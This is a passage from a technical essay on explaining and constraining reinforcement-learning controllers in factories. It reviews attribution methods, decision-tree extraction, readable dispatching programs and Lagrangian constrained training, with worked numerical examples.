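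Other results fit less well. The paper lists type 6 among the types whose ample stock favours making type 5, but its own table gives −0.06, which has the wrong sign. It also calls the values for type 8 too low for a firm conclusion, although the largest, −0.18, is slightly greater in magnitude than any for type 5. With DeepSHAP, high demand for type 1 later in the planning period counted towards making type 8. The researchers' explanation, that type 8 was more urgent over the next 24 hours, is plausible, but they had not predicted the result. They acknowledge having no precise rule for how large a deviation must be to reject a hypothesis.

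The two hypotheses are also hard to refute together, because either can be used to explain evidence against the other. If ample stock of a type makes the network more likely to produce it, which contradicts the criticality hypothesis, the network may be avoiding a setup. If the network is less likely to produce a type it has just made, another type may have become critical. The researchers also wrote the hypotheses after studying the record of decisions, including the order of the lots, so some agreement with that record was to be expected.

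A more basic problem is that the hypotheses come from the reward, so the test can show that a network has learned what the reward favors, but not that the reward favors the right thing. In the earlier example with a common type and a rare one, the order that left final assembly idle for 15 minutes scored better on criticality. A network that had learned this order would respond to criticality as the hypothesis predicts and would pass the test.

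### The products that the network never made

For types 2, 4 and 6, the Input × Gradient values were at most about 0.00006, and most DeepSHAP values were close to zero. Type 3 was an exception, with Input × Gradient values of up to 0.07 in size, comparable to those for type 7. Fischer and colleagues take the small values as support for their expectation that products the network did not make should matter less.

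But small values are almost inevitable here if the method explains probabilities, as the numbers suggest. With the formula given earlier for turning scores into probabilities, and η = 1, the slope of the probability of action a is

∂π_a/∂x = π_a × (∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂x).

The whole expression is multiplied by π_a, so if the network gives type 2 a probability of one in ten million, its attributions will also be tiny, however strongly its score depends on the stock. The bracket is close to zero when the network is almost certain to choose a, so a favoured product can have tiny attributions too. This may have happened in the researchers' second check, on a different week, when the network chose type 4 for 37 lots and type 5 for 30. Type 4 was the most frequent choice, but its largest Input × Gradient value was about 0.000000004.

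For that second week, the DeepSHAP results mostly matched the hypotheses, but ample stock of type 4 seemed to count in favour of making more of it. The researchers attributed this to saving setups, since no other type was urgent.

The explanations for types 2, 3, 4 and 6 apply only to the first week. Stocks of all four were high, there was no unmet demand for them over the next 24 hours, and little in the recorded states pushed the network towards making them. For types 3, 4 and 6, unmet demand was zero up to the end of the planning period, so the action mask should have excluded them whatever the network's output. A planner would want to know whether the network makes type 2 in time when its stock runs low, which attributions from that week cannot show. An engineer could find out with a perturbation test, by cutting the stock of type 2 and raising its demand in some recorded states, then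 checking whether the network switches to making it. Fischer and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Compressed air

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) did include perturbation tests. The researchers trained a network to run the compressors of a tool factory. The plant has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, and about 5 m³ of storage. The network receives the pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level, and sets the compressors' output. The researchers built their simulator from about two weeks of measurements.

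The reward is the negative sum of three costs:

R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching).

C_energy is the price of the electricity used. P_switching applies when the fixed-speed compressor turns on and off more often than its manufacturer allows. The pressure penalty is

P_pressure = α × max(0, p/p_ref − 1),

where p is the tank pressure, p_ref is the reference pressure and α is a weight. This formula only penalises pressure above the reference. Taken literally, the highest possible reward, zero, would go to a policy that left every compressor off. The trained policy does keep the pressure up, so the simulator probably enforces a lower limit that the published formula omits.

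On a representative day of recorded demand, the policy held a lower average pressure than the factory's installed controller, stayed below the 8 bar limit and used about 4% less energy. Bezold and colleagues leave a comparison over more days to later work because they are mainly interested in explaining the policy.

The researchers first ran perturbation tests, in which they fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, output rose with demand. The rise was smooth with one compressor, but with three, output jumped at certain points as more machines came in, much as it would under ordinary compressor control. The researchers then measured gradient sensitivity in 800 random states. Finally, they computed SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 others as background.

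Pressure dominated both the SHAP and gradient sensitivity rankings, usually followed by the first forecast value, which covers the next five seconds. The compressors' levels mattered little. In the single-compressor version, pressure had an average absolute SHAP value of 0.374, on a scale where 1 is the compressor's maximum setting. The directions of the effects also made sense, since low pressure and high forecast demand both increased output. The two rankings differed in one version with three compressors and three forecast values, where only SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value.

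The researchers also explained a network that had completed only five training iterations. Its most important input was the level of that same compressor, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy works reasonably well. A supporter of explanations could reply that the odd ranking was a useful warning, though poor rewards would have revealed the same problem with less work.

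This is better evidence than attributions alone, because the perturbation tests show how the policy behaves and the other two methods broadly agree with them. But the network includes a memory component, so its output can depend on earlier readings as well as current ones, and tests on single, fixed states can miss this. Bezold and colleagues also say that nobody can fully endorse such a controller for safety-critical systems without more research on rare scenarios and adversarial ones, such as deliberate manipulation of the inputs. They nevertheless conclude that the approach is suitable for real-world deployment, which their evidence supports for ordinary conditions at most.

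### An industrial cooling system

Stobert and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt studied a larger system, the central cooling plant of a metal-processing company. It has three water circuits, six cooling towers, two chillers and two heat exchangers. Every two minutes, the network reads 36 inputs and sets 13 outputs, 11 on/off switches and two valve positions. Its reward combines energy cost, temperature violations, switching and a penalty for undesired states in which the system has to override the network's actions.

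In simulation, the network cut energy costs by 29% compared with conventional rules in the year used for training, and by 15.7% in a later year not used for training. To explain the network, the researchers applied KernelSHAP to one hot September day from the training year and looked most closely at one of the chillers.

Warm water returning from the production machines made the network *less* likely to switch on the chiller, which at first looked wrong. A second input, the temperature of the water coming from the cooling towers to the heat exchanger, explains this result. When the returning water is warm and the tower water is cool, the heat exchanger can transfer the heat to the towers, which costs much less than running a chiller. The network used the chiller mainly when this temperature difference became too small. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which Stobert and colleagues call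 free-cooling-first.

This is probably the best example of what supporters hope for. An engineer who saw the chiller off while warm water was coming back might have overridden the network, and the explanation gives a physical reason not to. But the researchers inferred the strategy from attributions on a single day, when the network saved 40%, far more than its yearly average. A simple perturbation test would have been to raise only the temperature of the tower water and see whether the chiller came on. It would also be useful to explain a day from the second year when the network did badly.

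The electricity price and the weather had almost no influence. Stobert and colleagues conclude that internal temperatures matter more than outside information in this plant, but the network may also have ignored the price and weather because it never learned to use them. Attributions cannot distinguish these two explanations, though they do give reason not to expect this network to shift the plant's cooling to cheaper hours.

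The researchers suggest using the attributions to drop unimportant inputs and retrain the network, or extracting readable rules from it. Laflamme (2024), in *Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar for gear shifting by copying a trained network into a small decision tree. But none of the three factory studies reports a fault that an explanation exposed and engineers then fixed, and none tested its explanations on the people who would use them. The studies provide some evidence that explanations help with checking a network, but very little that explanations help with correcting it or getting people to accept it.

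### Impossible combinations of inputs

The Shapley values used in these studies are also open to a technical objection, because the usual way of filling in unknown inputs treats them as independent, and in a plant they rarely are. Suppose final assembly uses a steady 20 units of a product an hour, or 480 a day. A buffer of 400 units then lasts 20 hours and leaves 80 units of the day's demand unmet. To calculate a Shapley value, the software may keep the 20 hours of stock but take the unmet demand from a background state in which the buffer was empty. The network then receives 20 hours of stock together with an unmet demand of 480, which cannot happen at that rate of use.

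The appliance network has another such problem with the eight inputs that record which type pre-assembly made last. Exactly one of them should be 1, but mixing two states can produce one in which the last lot was both type 5 and type 8. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a similar example from census data of a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship is "husband".

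A network has never trained on such states, so its output there can be almost anything, but the average still includes it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the resulting error in an artificial task with a known answer. Each case had 20 readings that normally agreed with one another, and in the abnormal cases the first five disagreed with the rest. A correct explanation should have given those five the most credit. The usual method failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise, so an engineer using it to look for faulty sensors would often have checked the wrong ones.

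Fischer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect it caused a few unrealistic points in their plots. Bezold and colleagues used random background states. If they drew each input independently, some of those states may contain demand patterns that never occur in the factory, because forecasts for moments five seconds apart are normally similar.

Frye and colleagues propose filling in the unknown inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. If the stock lasts 20 hours, the software then uses only levels of demand that occur with such a stock. These conditional Shapley values made far fewer errors in their test. But someone has to estimate which values go together, and any error in that estimate carries over into the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this estimation has to cover the subsets of inputs,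 whose number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Using only recorded states has a different defect, which *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) mentions. If no two records share the same value of any input, knowing one input, such as the stock level, identifies the whole state, so all the inputs get equal credit.

Conditional values can also give credit to an input that the network does not use. For example, a policy might use only stock, in a plant where demand always moves with stock, so that either one reveals the other. Suppose the average score is 50 and the current score is 80. Once either input is known, the expected score is 80, so the conditional method gives each 15 points, while the usual method gives all 30 to stock. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data. They trained a model without body mass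 index, and the conditional method still assigned importance to it because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

They argue that neither method is right in general. The usual method worked better for finding which changes would most reduce a loan applicant's predicted risk of default, because it gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. The conditional method worked better for finding which genes drive a simulated response to a drug, because the aim was to learn about the biology, not about the particular model. In a plant, someone who asks what happens if the demand sensor fails needs the usual method, but someone who asks what information about the plant lies behind the network's decisions may do better with the conditional one.

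Correlation does not always make Shapley values worse. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) compares them with a simpler test of each sensor alone. With two sensors, the Shapley test was worse at locating a fault in some cases with strong negative correlation and better in some with strong positive correlation.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the calculation to states close to the real data. In a test on a model that ignored one of its two inputs, correlation distorted the credit for that input much less than under the conditional method. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) excludes combinations that break known rules. In its example, the usual method combined a loan applicant's age of 35 with the life stage "older" and ranked life stage as the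 most important input. Enforcing the rule that age determines life stage reduced the credit for life stage from 0.23 to zero and put age first. A rule of this kind could stop the software from giving the appliance network an input in which the last lot was two types at once. It would help less with stock and demand where they tend to move together but no exact rule connects them.

The conditional method has a further drawback for foreseeing undesired behaviour, though Frye and colleagues present it as an advantage. It evaluates networks only on the data, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically there. Two schedulers could agree in every recorded state, receive identical explanations, and still choose differently the first time a machine fails in a way the records do not contain. The usual method does test a network outside the recorded states, but many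 of the states it tries could never occur in the plant.

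## The case for policies that people can read

When a plant relies on attributions, a network makes the decisions and a separate explanation of them may be wrong. Advocates of readable policies reject this arrangement for any decision that matters. They want the plant to run on the same rule that people check.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that is simpler than a model must differ from it in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Someone who relies on the explanation usually doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. Where the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a defendant's age and number of past convictions, a carefully built simple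 model often predicts about as well as a complex one. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, a simple one is probably among them.

Dispatching has inputs of this kind, such as due dates, queue lengths and processing times, which supports the argument. But Rudin wrote mainly about predictions, and a dispatching policy also changes the states in which it is used later. A simple policy that is nearly as good at each decision could still lead to much longer queues. The argument should therefore be tested in simulated or real plants, and the results will depend on how engineers obtain the readable policy.

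### Copying a network into a decision tree

A plant that already has a good network can try to turn it into a small tree:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record the states it meets.
2. Label each state with the action the network chose.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the state.
4. Let the tree control the simulated plant, and record the states that it reaches.
5. Label these new states with the action the network would have chosen, add them to the data and fit a new tree. Repeat from step 4 until the tree stops improving.

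The last two steps are there because small disagreements add up. Suppose the tree differs from the network in 5% of decisions and a shift has 100 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of a shift without any is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. After the first disagreement, the queues differ from those in the original recordings, and the tree has not learned how to handle them. Relabelling fills this gap, though the network's labels may be poor in states that its own decisions would never have led to.

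The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of tested states in which the tree and the network choose the same action:

fidelity = (states with the same choice) / (states tested).

A tree can have 95% fidelity and still miss the decisions that matter most. Suppose a machine has three options: continue with the current product type, switch to another type, or take an urgent lot. The engineer wants a tree that tests only one condition. Tree A switches if the next station has plenty of the current type. Tree B takes an urgent lot if one is waiting. Otherwise, both continue with the current type.

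| Situation | Decisions | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent lot, next station short of the current type | 700 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| No urgent lot, next station has plenty | 250 | Switch | Switch | Continue |
| Urgent lot waiting | 50 | Take urgent lot | Continue or switch | Take urgent lot |

Tree A has a fidelity of 95% and Tree B only 75%, so a program that maximises fidelity returns Tree A, which never takes an urgent lot. An engineer who reads Tree A as an explanation will conclude that the network ignores urgent lots, when it actually takes every one.

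Step 4 would expose this mistake. Tree A leaves an urgent lot in the queue, so an urgent lot is waiting at every later decision and the tree's choice differs from the network's each time. A mistake is harder to catch when its consequences remove the evidence. If the neglected lot corrodes after an hour and leaves the queue as scrap, the next state looks normal again.

One remedy is to give more weight to states where a wrong choice does more harm, as in VIPER, an extraction method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. If each decision with an urgent lot counts 20 times, the weighted fidelity of Tree A falls to 950/1,950, or 49%, and that of Tree B rises to 1,700/1,950, or 87%. VIPER calculates the weights from the trained system's own estimates of future reward, so if the reward undervalues urgent lots, their weights will be too low.

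Studies of explainable reinforcement learning rarely assess fidelity and mostly offer visualisations, according to a review cited by Fischer and colleagues. Their own rebuilt copy of the appliance network had a fidelity of 95%, but that figure doesn't show whether the five decisions that differed were harmless.

If the tree replaces the network, fidelity matters less, and engineers should judge the tree by the schedules it produces. A tree that differs from the network by avoiding one of its mistakes is an improvement. Engineers can also repair the tree by hand. Anyone who knows that the machine handles urgent lots will notice that Tree A has no branch for them, and adding a check for urgent lots at the top makes the tree match the network in all 1,000 cases. Changing one behaviour of a network usually requires retraining, which may change other behaviours too.

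*Explainable reinforcement learning in production control of job shop manufacturing system* (Kuhnle, May and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated job shop based on a real semiconductor plant. It combines neural networks, for their accuracy, with decision trees, for their clarity, to generate control strategies that people can understand, such as dispatching heuristics. It also uses plant experts' knowledge to design a better learning system, so the readable strategies and the network could each improve the other. The work follows Kuhnle's dissertation, *Adaptive Order Dispatching based on Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which learned dispatchers outperformed rule-based heuristics in two scenarios from a chipmaker. Managers deciding whether to use an extracted heuristic would need to know how large the tree is and how much of the learned dispatchers' advantage it keeps.

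Koulinas, Paraschos and Koulouriotis (2024), in *A machine learning framework for explainable knowledge mining*, used several tree algorithms to summarise policies learned for a harder problem, controlling production, maintenance and quality together in a plant whose equipment wears out.

Copying may not be the best way to get a good tree. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a tree whose branching is gradual during training, so the learning algorithm can adjust the whole tree directly, as it would a network. The trees equalled or outperformed a neural network on every task in the study, and earned up to seven times the average reward of a tree fitted to a fixed batch of data. The study did not test the trees in a factory, but its results suggest that some of the performance lost in copying is due to the fitting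 method rather than the tree's small size.

### Networks that choose among known rules

Some designers keep the network but have it select from a few established dispatching rules at each decision. It applies the selected rule, which determines the next job. Panzer, Bender and Gronau (2023) did this in *A deep reinforcement learning based hyper-heuristic for modular production control* for a simulated plant that makes steel and aluminium shafts. The plant consists of modules, some for machining and some for moving orders between them. The five available rules are: first in, first out within the module; first in, first out across the whole plant; shortest processing time; earliest due date; and highest priority.

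They compared the system with each rule on its own over a simulated five-day week. The table gives average lateness in minutes.

| Policy | Orders finished | All orders | Standard orders | High-priority orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks choosing rules | 2,734 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Earliest due date | 2,718 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| First in, first out (module) | 2,722 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Highest priority | 2,678 | 20.8 | 28.0 | 0.3 |
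| Shortest processing time | 2,656 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 31.4 |

Panzer and colleagues report that their system cut lateness by 39.5% relative to the average of the five rules, but earliest due date alone had slightly less overall lateness than the system. The networks did achieve a compromise, with high-priority orders much less late than under earliest due date and standard orders much less late than under highest priority. The comparison leaves out short, readable combinations of these rules, such as "highest priority first, unless a standard order is already 15 minutes late", which might have achieved a similar compromise without a network.

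The compromise also appeared in a five-hour run on a physical test bed. Average lateness was 9.8 minutes, the same as under first in, first out. Lateness fell from 14.1 to 1.1 minutes for high-priority orders but rose from 9.4 to 12.8 minutes for standard ones. Only about a dozen orders in each run were high-priority, so the improvement for those orders is less certain than it looks.

With this design, people can read each rule and list every order that could come next, because the next order must be the first choice of at least one rule. If ten orders are waiting, at most five could be chosen, and often fewer, since several rules may pick the same one. A supervisor can therefore rule out some odd choices in advance, which is impossible with a network that scores orders directly.

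The switching between rules is still opaque. The network for the top module has 88 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and nobody can tell from its nearly 20,000 weights when it will change from earliest due date to shortest processing time. That matters because a sensible rule can do harm if the plant follows it for too long. Shortest processing time let orders that needed labelling or coating pile up until they blocked the buffers, and the plant finished 78 fewer orders than it did under the networks. A supervisor who sees the network use that rule can understand why it chose a particular order, but can't tell how long it will keep using the rule.

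Panzer and colleagues found that a fixed rule worked about as well as a network for two simple modules, so they used first in, first out for those. Plants that want to limit opacity without giving up networks altogether could follow this example and use a network only where it outperforms a fixed rule.

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) describes a project that will combine a neural network, which detects problems, with a knowledge graph, a readable web of linked engineering facts that supplies the reasons. If the network detects pores in a weld, the graph can trace them to excessive travel speed, and a person will assess the suggested correction. The team has no results yet but plans case studies on weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and on assembly-line rebalancing with General Motors. The detection step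 would remain opaque, so engineers could check why the system attributed the pores to travel speed but not why it detected them.

### Searching for rules and short programs

A computer can also search for a readable rule directly, without the network. The older way is genetic programming. The program starts with a population of random formulas that score each waiting job, runs each formula in a simulator, and keeps the ones that produce the best schedules. It then makes new formulas by swapping parts between good ones or changing a part at random, and repeats the process over many generations.

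A simple formula of this kind is p + q, where p is the job's processing time in hours and q is the hours of work already waiting at its next machine. The job with the lowest score goes first, which favours short jobs that are not heading for a long queue. If a random change turns the formula into p + q × s, where s is the hours the job has to spare before its due date, a long queue lowers the score of a late job, because s is negative. If two jobs each take three hours and are two hours late, the one heading for ten hours of waiting work scores −17 and the one heading for two hours scores −1, so the job heading for the longer queue goes first.

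An engineer can find this fault in a minute by trying a negative value for s, even if no job ever ran late in the simulations. Finding it in a formula of 40 terms takes much longer. *EvoSpeak* (2025) notes that evolved rules for large job shops can become so deeply nested that practitioners cannot follow them, although in theory anyone can read them. It proposes using a language model to explain them in ordinary words. That brings back a separate explanation that can be wrong, but engineers can at least check it against the formula.

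Language models can also write the rules. In a typical system, the model proposes a rule as code, a simulator scores it, and the model then tries to improve on the best rules so far. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) lists several such systems for job shops and assembly lines. *EvoDR* (2026) evolves dispatching rules for a flexible assembly flow shop in this way, and *DSevolve* (2026) evolves a portfolio of rules for a job shop with changing conditions. With a portfolio, plant staff again need to know how the system chooses which rule to use.

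Rules written by language models can also be hard to read. *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025) describes rules for a single machine that recalculate a score for every remaining job after each choice. The paper acknowledges that using language models makes the resulting algorithms less explainable. The model kept adding improvements to earlier versions, so the logic became harder to follow. One rule checks conditions that a specialist could recognise as similar to those Emmons derived in 1969 for reducing lateness, but it did not perform best.

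Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, built readability into the search from the start. Their system, ProRL, writes short programs that switch between five known dispatching rules, much as Panzer's networks do. The conditions for switching use only five numbers between them:

- LD, how evenly the load is spread over the machines;
- AM, the share of machines that are available;
- AO, the share of operations that are available;
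- JD, how balanced the remaining times of the jobs are;
- ST, how balanced the shortest remaining operation times are.

An outer search changes the structure of the program, and an inner search adjusts the weights in its conditions. One of the programs it found has three lines:

- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, take the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, take the job with the fewest operations remaining.
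- Otherwise, take the job with the shortest processing time.

An engineer can see without running this program that none of its three rules uses a job's due date or how long the job has been waiting. In a plant where new jobs keep arriving, a job could therefore wait indefinitely while others overtake it. This does no harm in the test problems, where all the jobs are there from the start, but a plant would have to fix it before using the program.

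The switching is harder to judge. Suppose all five numbers are 0.5. The first condition comes to 0.235, so the program prefers jobs with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the first condition falls to −0.133 and the second comes to 0.307, so the program prefers jobs with the fewest operations remaining, which is close to the opposite. A planner can check this arithmetic, but would need to know what an ST of 0.7 looks like on the shop floor to say whether the switch makes sense. Hu and colleagues limit their programs to a depth of four because people struggle with larger ones. If depth means the number of conditions in a row, a program within that limit can still have 15 conditions with six weights each, or 90 numbers.

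### What readability costs

Hu and colleagues provide the most useful figures on this question, because they tested readable programs and networks on the same public job-shop problems. The table shows how much longer each method's schedule takes than the best known schedule, for four problem sizes from a standard set by Taillard. The first column uses whichever of the five dispatching rules did best on each problem. For end-to-end networks, which schedule jobs directly instead of choosing rules, the table gives the best figure from earlier papers for each size.

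| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | ProRL program | Best end-to-end network | Solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

At all 16 sizes in the two main problem sets, the programs beat the network that chose among the same rules. They also took about 22 minutes to train, while the network took more than an hour. So readability did not worsen results or lengthen training in that comparison. However, Hu and colleagues attribute the network's poor results partly to the reward, which it received only at the end of each schedule. A network with more frequent rewards might have done better.

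The end-to-end networks did better than the programs at 13 of the 16 sizes, by between 0.1 and 3.1 percentage points. They can pick any available job, whereas ProRL can pick only a job that one of its five rules puts first. Some of the difference may therefore come from the small set of rules and not from readability as such. The limit on depth also has a price in theory. Hu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the value lost by a program of depth d is at most

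(L_V + L_Q)/(1 − γ) × cᵈ,

where L_V and L_Q measure how quickly the value of a state and of an action can change from one state to a neighbouring one, γ is the discount factor, and c is the largest share of the states that can remain on one side of a condition. If c is 0.7, the last factor is 0.24 at a depth of four and 0.06 at a depth of eight. The comparison is with the best possible way of switching between the same five rules, so a deeper program can't make up for a rule that is missing from the set.

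All these results come from problems in which every job and processing time is known in advance and no machine fails. ProRL also trained a separate program for each problem, so the table gives little evidence of how well a fixed program would handle new orders. In the chip plant that Stöckermann and colleagues simulated, the opaque policy outperformed well-tuned readable rules by a few per cent at most.

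A plant can weigh such a difference against the risk of undesired behaviour. If the best known schedule for the 50 × 15 problems lasts 100 hours, the readable program's schedule lasts 105.8 hours and the best network's 102.7, so the network saves about three hours per schedule. If a deadlock stops the plant for 12 hours, the network is still the better choice as long as it causes fewer than about one extra deadlock in every four schedules. But on the 40 × 15 problems in the second set, the network saves only 0.11 hours, and one extra deadlock in about 110 schedules would cancel that out. Engineers would have to simulate a great many schedules to detect a deadlock that rare in a network. With a readable program, they can also look for the conditions that would cause one, although they may read a rule correctly and still not foresee its effects on a whole plant.

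## The case for putting limits into training

Explanations and readable policies both require someone to work out how a policy makes its decisions. Supporters of constrained training think this is unnecessary if the policy has learned to respect stated limits, such as a maximum temperature. Engineers write the limits into the training problem, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy that gets the highest reward within them. Operators can then use whichever network performs best and check it by counting how often it breaches the limits.

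### Penalties and their weights

The usual way to teach a network a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every breach, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose a process has two settings. The fast one yields a reward of 10 an hour but exceeds a temperature limit in 2% of hours, and the slow one yields 7 and never exceeds it. With a penalty of w per breach, the fast setting yields an average of 10 − 0.02w an hour, which equals 7 when w is 150. The learner always uses the fast setting if the penalty is below 150 and the slow one if it is above. If the plant can tolerate breaches in 1% of hours, no penalty reliably produces that rate. At 150 every mixture of the two settings scores the same, so the reward does not steer training toward the mixture with a 1% breach rate.

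*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar jump in a simulated four-legged robot trained to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but constantly broke the limit, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

The learner may also pass over a good option whatever the penalty. Suppose a medium setting earns 8.2 an hour and breaks the limit in 1% of hours. For a plant that must choose one setting and can tolerate that rate, medium is the best choice. But medium beats slow only if the penalty is below 120, and it beats fast only if the penalty is above 180, so no penalty makes the learner choose it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that fixed penalty weights can fail in this way when a problem is not convex, and deep learning problems are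 rarely convex.

Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it may take many training runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a network had to work without at least half of its connections, the search took seven full runs. They also object that with penalties, someone can relax a limit without others noticing. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, but anyone can see that a stated limit has moved from 200 to 205 degrees. They accept penalties for preferences, which in a plant might include smooth valve movements, but not for requirements.

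### A budget for breaches

A constrained decision problem keeps the breaches separate from the reward:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, here the number of breaches, and d is the budget. Hourly averages are easier to work with in the example. If the plant runs fast for a fraction p of the time, it earns 7 + 3p an hour and breaches the limit in a fraction 0.02p of hours. A budget of 1% of hours caps p at 0.5, so the best policy runs fast half the time and earns 8.5 an hour.

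The appliance line would fit this form well. The network could minimise setup effort subject to a limit of zero on idle time, so nobody would have to choose the weight α. But idle time would still show up too late to be an easy training signal, and a deadlock that ends a simulated run early could make the simulator undercount it.

Most algorithms for such problems use the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. It combines reward and cost in one formula,

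L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ is the current penalty weight. The algorithm improves the policy for this weight, measures the cost, and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

The step size η sets how fast λ rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it.

In the example, let λ start at 0 and η be 2,000. The learner runs fast and exceeds the budget by one percentage point, so λ rises by 20 in each round. After eight rounds, λ reaches 160 and the learner switches to slow. The breach rate drops to zero, λ falls to 140, and the learner switches back to fast and keeps alternating. Averaged over many rounds, it earns 8.5 and breaks the limit in 1% of hours, but the network that the engineers save always runs fast or always runs slow, depending on when they stop training. Real networks change more gradually, so the switching is less abrupt,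 but it can still happen.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general weakness. To remedy it, they train the network for many values of λ, give it λ as an additional input, and keep updating λ in operation. In the example, the plant would switch settings as its record of breaches changed. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the behaviour meets the limits on average over the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. Ramirez and colleagues describe another remedy, damping the changes in λ with a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative part).

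Adjusting the penalty's weight during training makes tuning easier. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes. When it met the target, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. A finer search might have found a good fixed penalty, but it would have meant more work for an engineer.

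Another option is to keep a fixed weight ρ and apply it to the square of the excess over the budget. The learner in the example then always settles slightly over the budget, at a breach rate of 0.01 + 75/ρ, which is 1.1% when ρ is 75,000 and 1.01% when ρ is 750,000. Larger weights also magnify the effect of chance. If 100 simulated hours contain three breaches by chance, the penalty is 30 with the smaller weight and 300 with the larger, in a process that earns about 8.5 an hour. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this generally match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight grows without bound, and that large weights can make training noisy and policies too cautious.

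### The breaches that an average permits

A plant that runs all year on the 8.5 policy breaks the limit during about 88 hours of the year. It earns 13,140 more than it would on the slow setting, or 150 per breach. That may be worthwhile if a breach means reworking a batch, but not if it means a runaway reaction. An average constraint also doesn't control when the breaches happen, so many could fall in the same week.

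Bloor and colleagues distinguish average constraints, which hold in expectation, from hard constraints, which hold at every step. Standard constrained training provides average constraints, but process plants typically need hard ones. They say average constraints are well suited to learning from samples but typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

An average is the right measure for some limits, such as a carbon cap, which concerns total emissions, so a single dirty hour does no special harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a producer that can use cheap, dirty energy or cleaner energy that costs 3 more per unit of output and saves 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide. Over ten training runs, the Lagrangian method met the cap, with 71% lower emissions and 31% less reward than unconstrained learning. Its final penalty weight on emissions was 1.40, which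 is plausible because clean energy becomes worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 1.20 per ton.

A budget of zero can turn an average constraint into a hard one, because a count of breaches averages zero only if there are none. In the example, a zero budget gives the slow setting. But the method breaks down if some breaches are unavoidable, as *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found for building temperatures. Some simulated runs began with the building outside its comfort limits, so every policy exceeded the zero budget and λ could only rise. The weight λ reached its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs, 50 times the largest fixed weight in the study. The two Lagrangian learners still averaged 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours outside the limits (two degrees too cold for three hours counts as six), compared with 4.3 for model predictive control with the same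 limits. The learners also used more energy than versions with a fixed weight of 2, although they broke the limits less.

A chance constraint, which falls between an average constraint and a hard one, requires a policy to stay within a limit with a set probability, such as 99%. If the 99% applies to each step separately, and the steps are independent, a batch of 100 steps stays within the limit throughout only 37% of the time. A joint chance constraint applies the 99% to the whole batch. Bloor and colleagues describe a method by Petsagkourakis and colleagues that trains a policy to meet a joint constraint by using safety margins called backoffs. If the real limit is 200 degrees, the network might train with a limit of 195. The algorithm chooses the margin by testing how often simulated batches break the real limit.

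### Updating the policy in small steps

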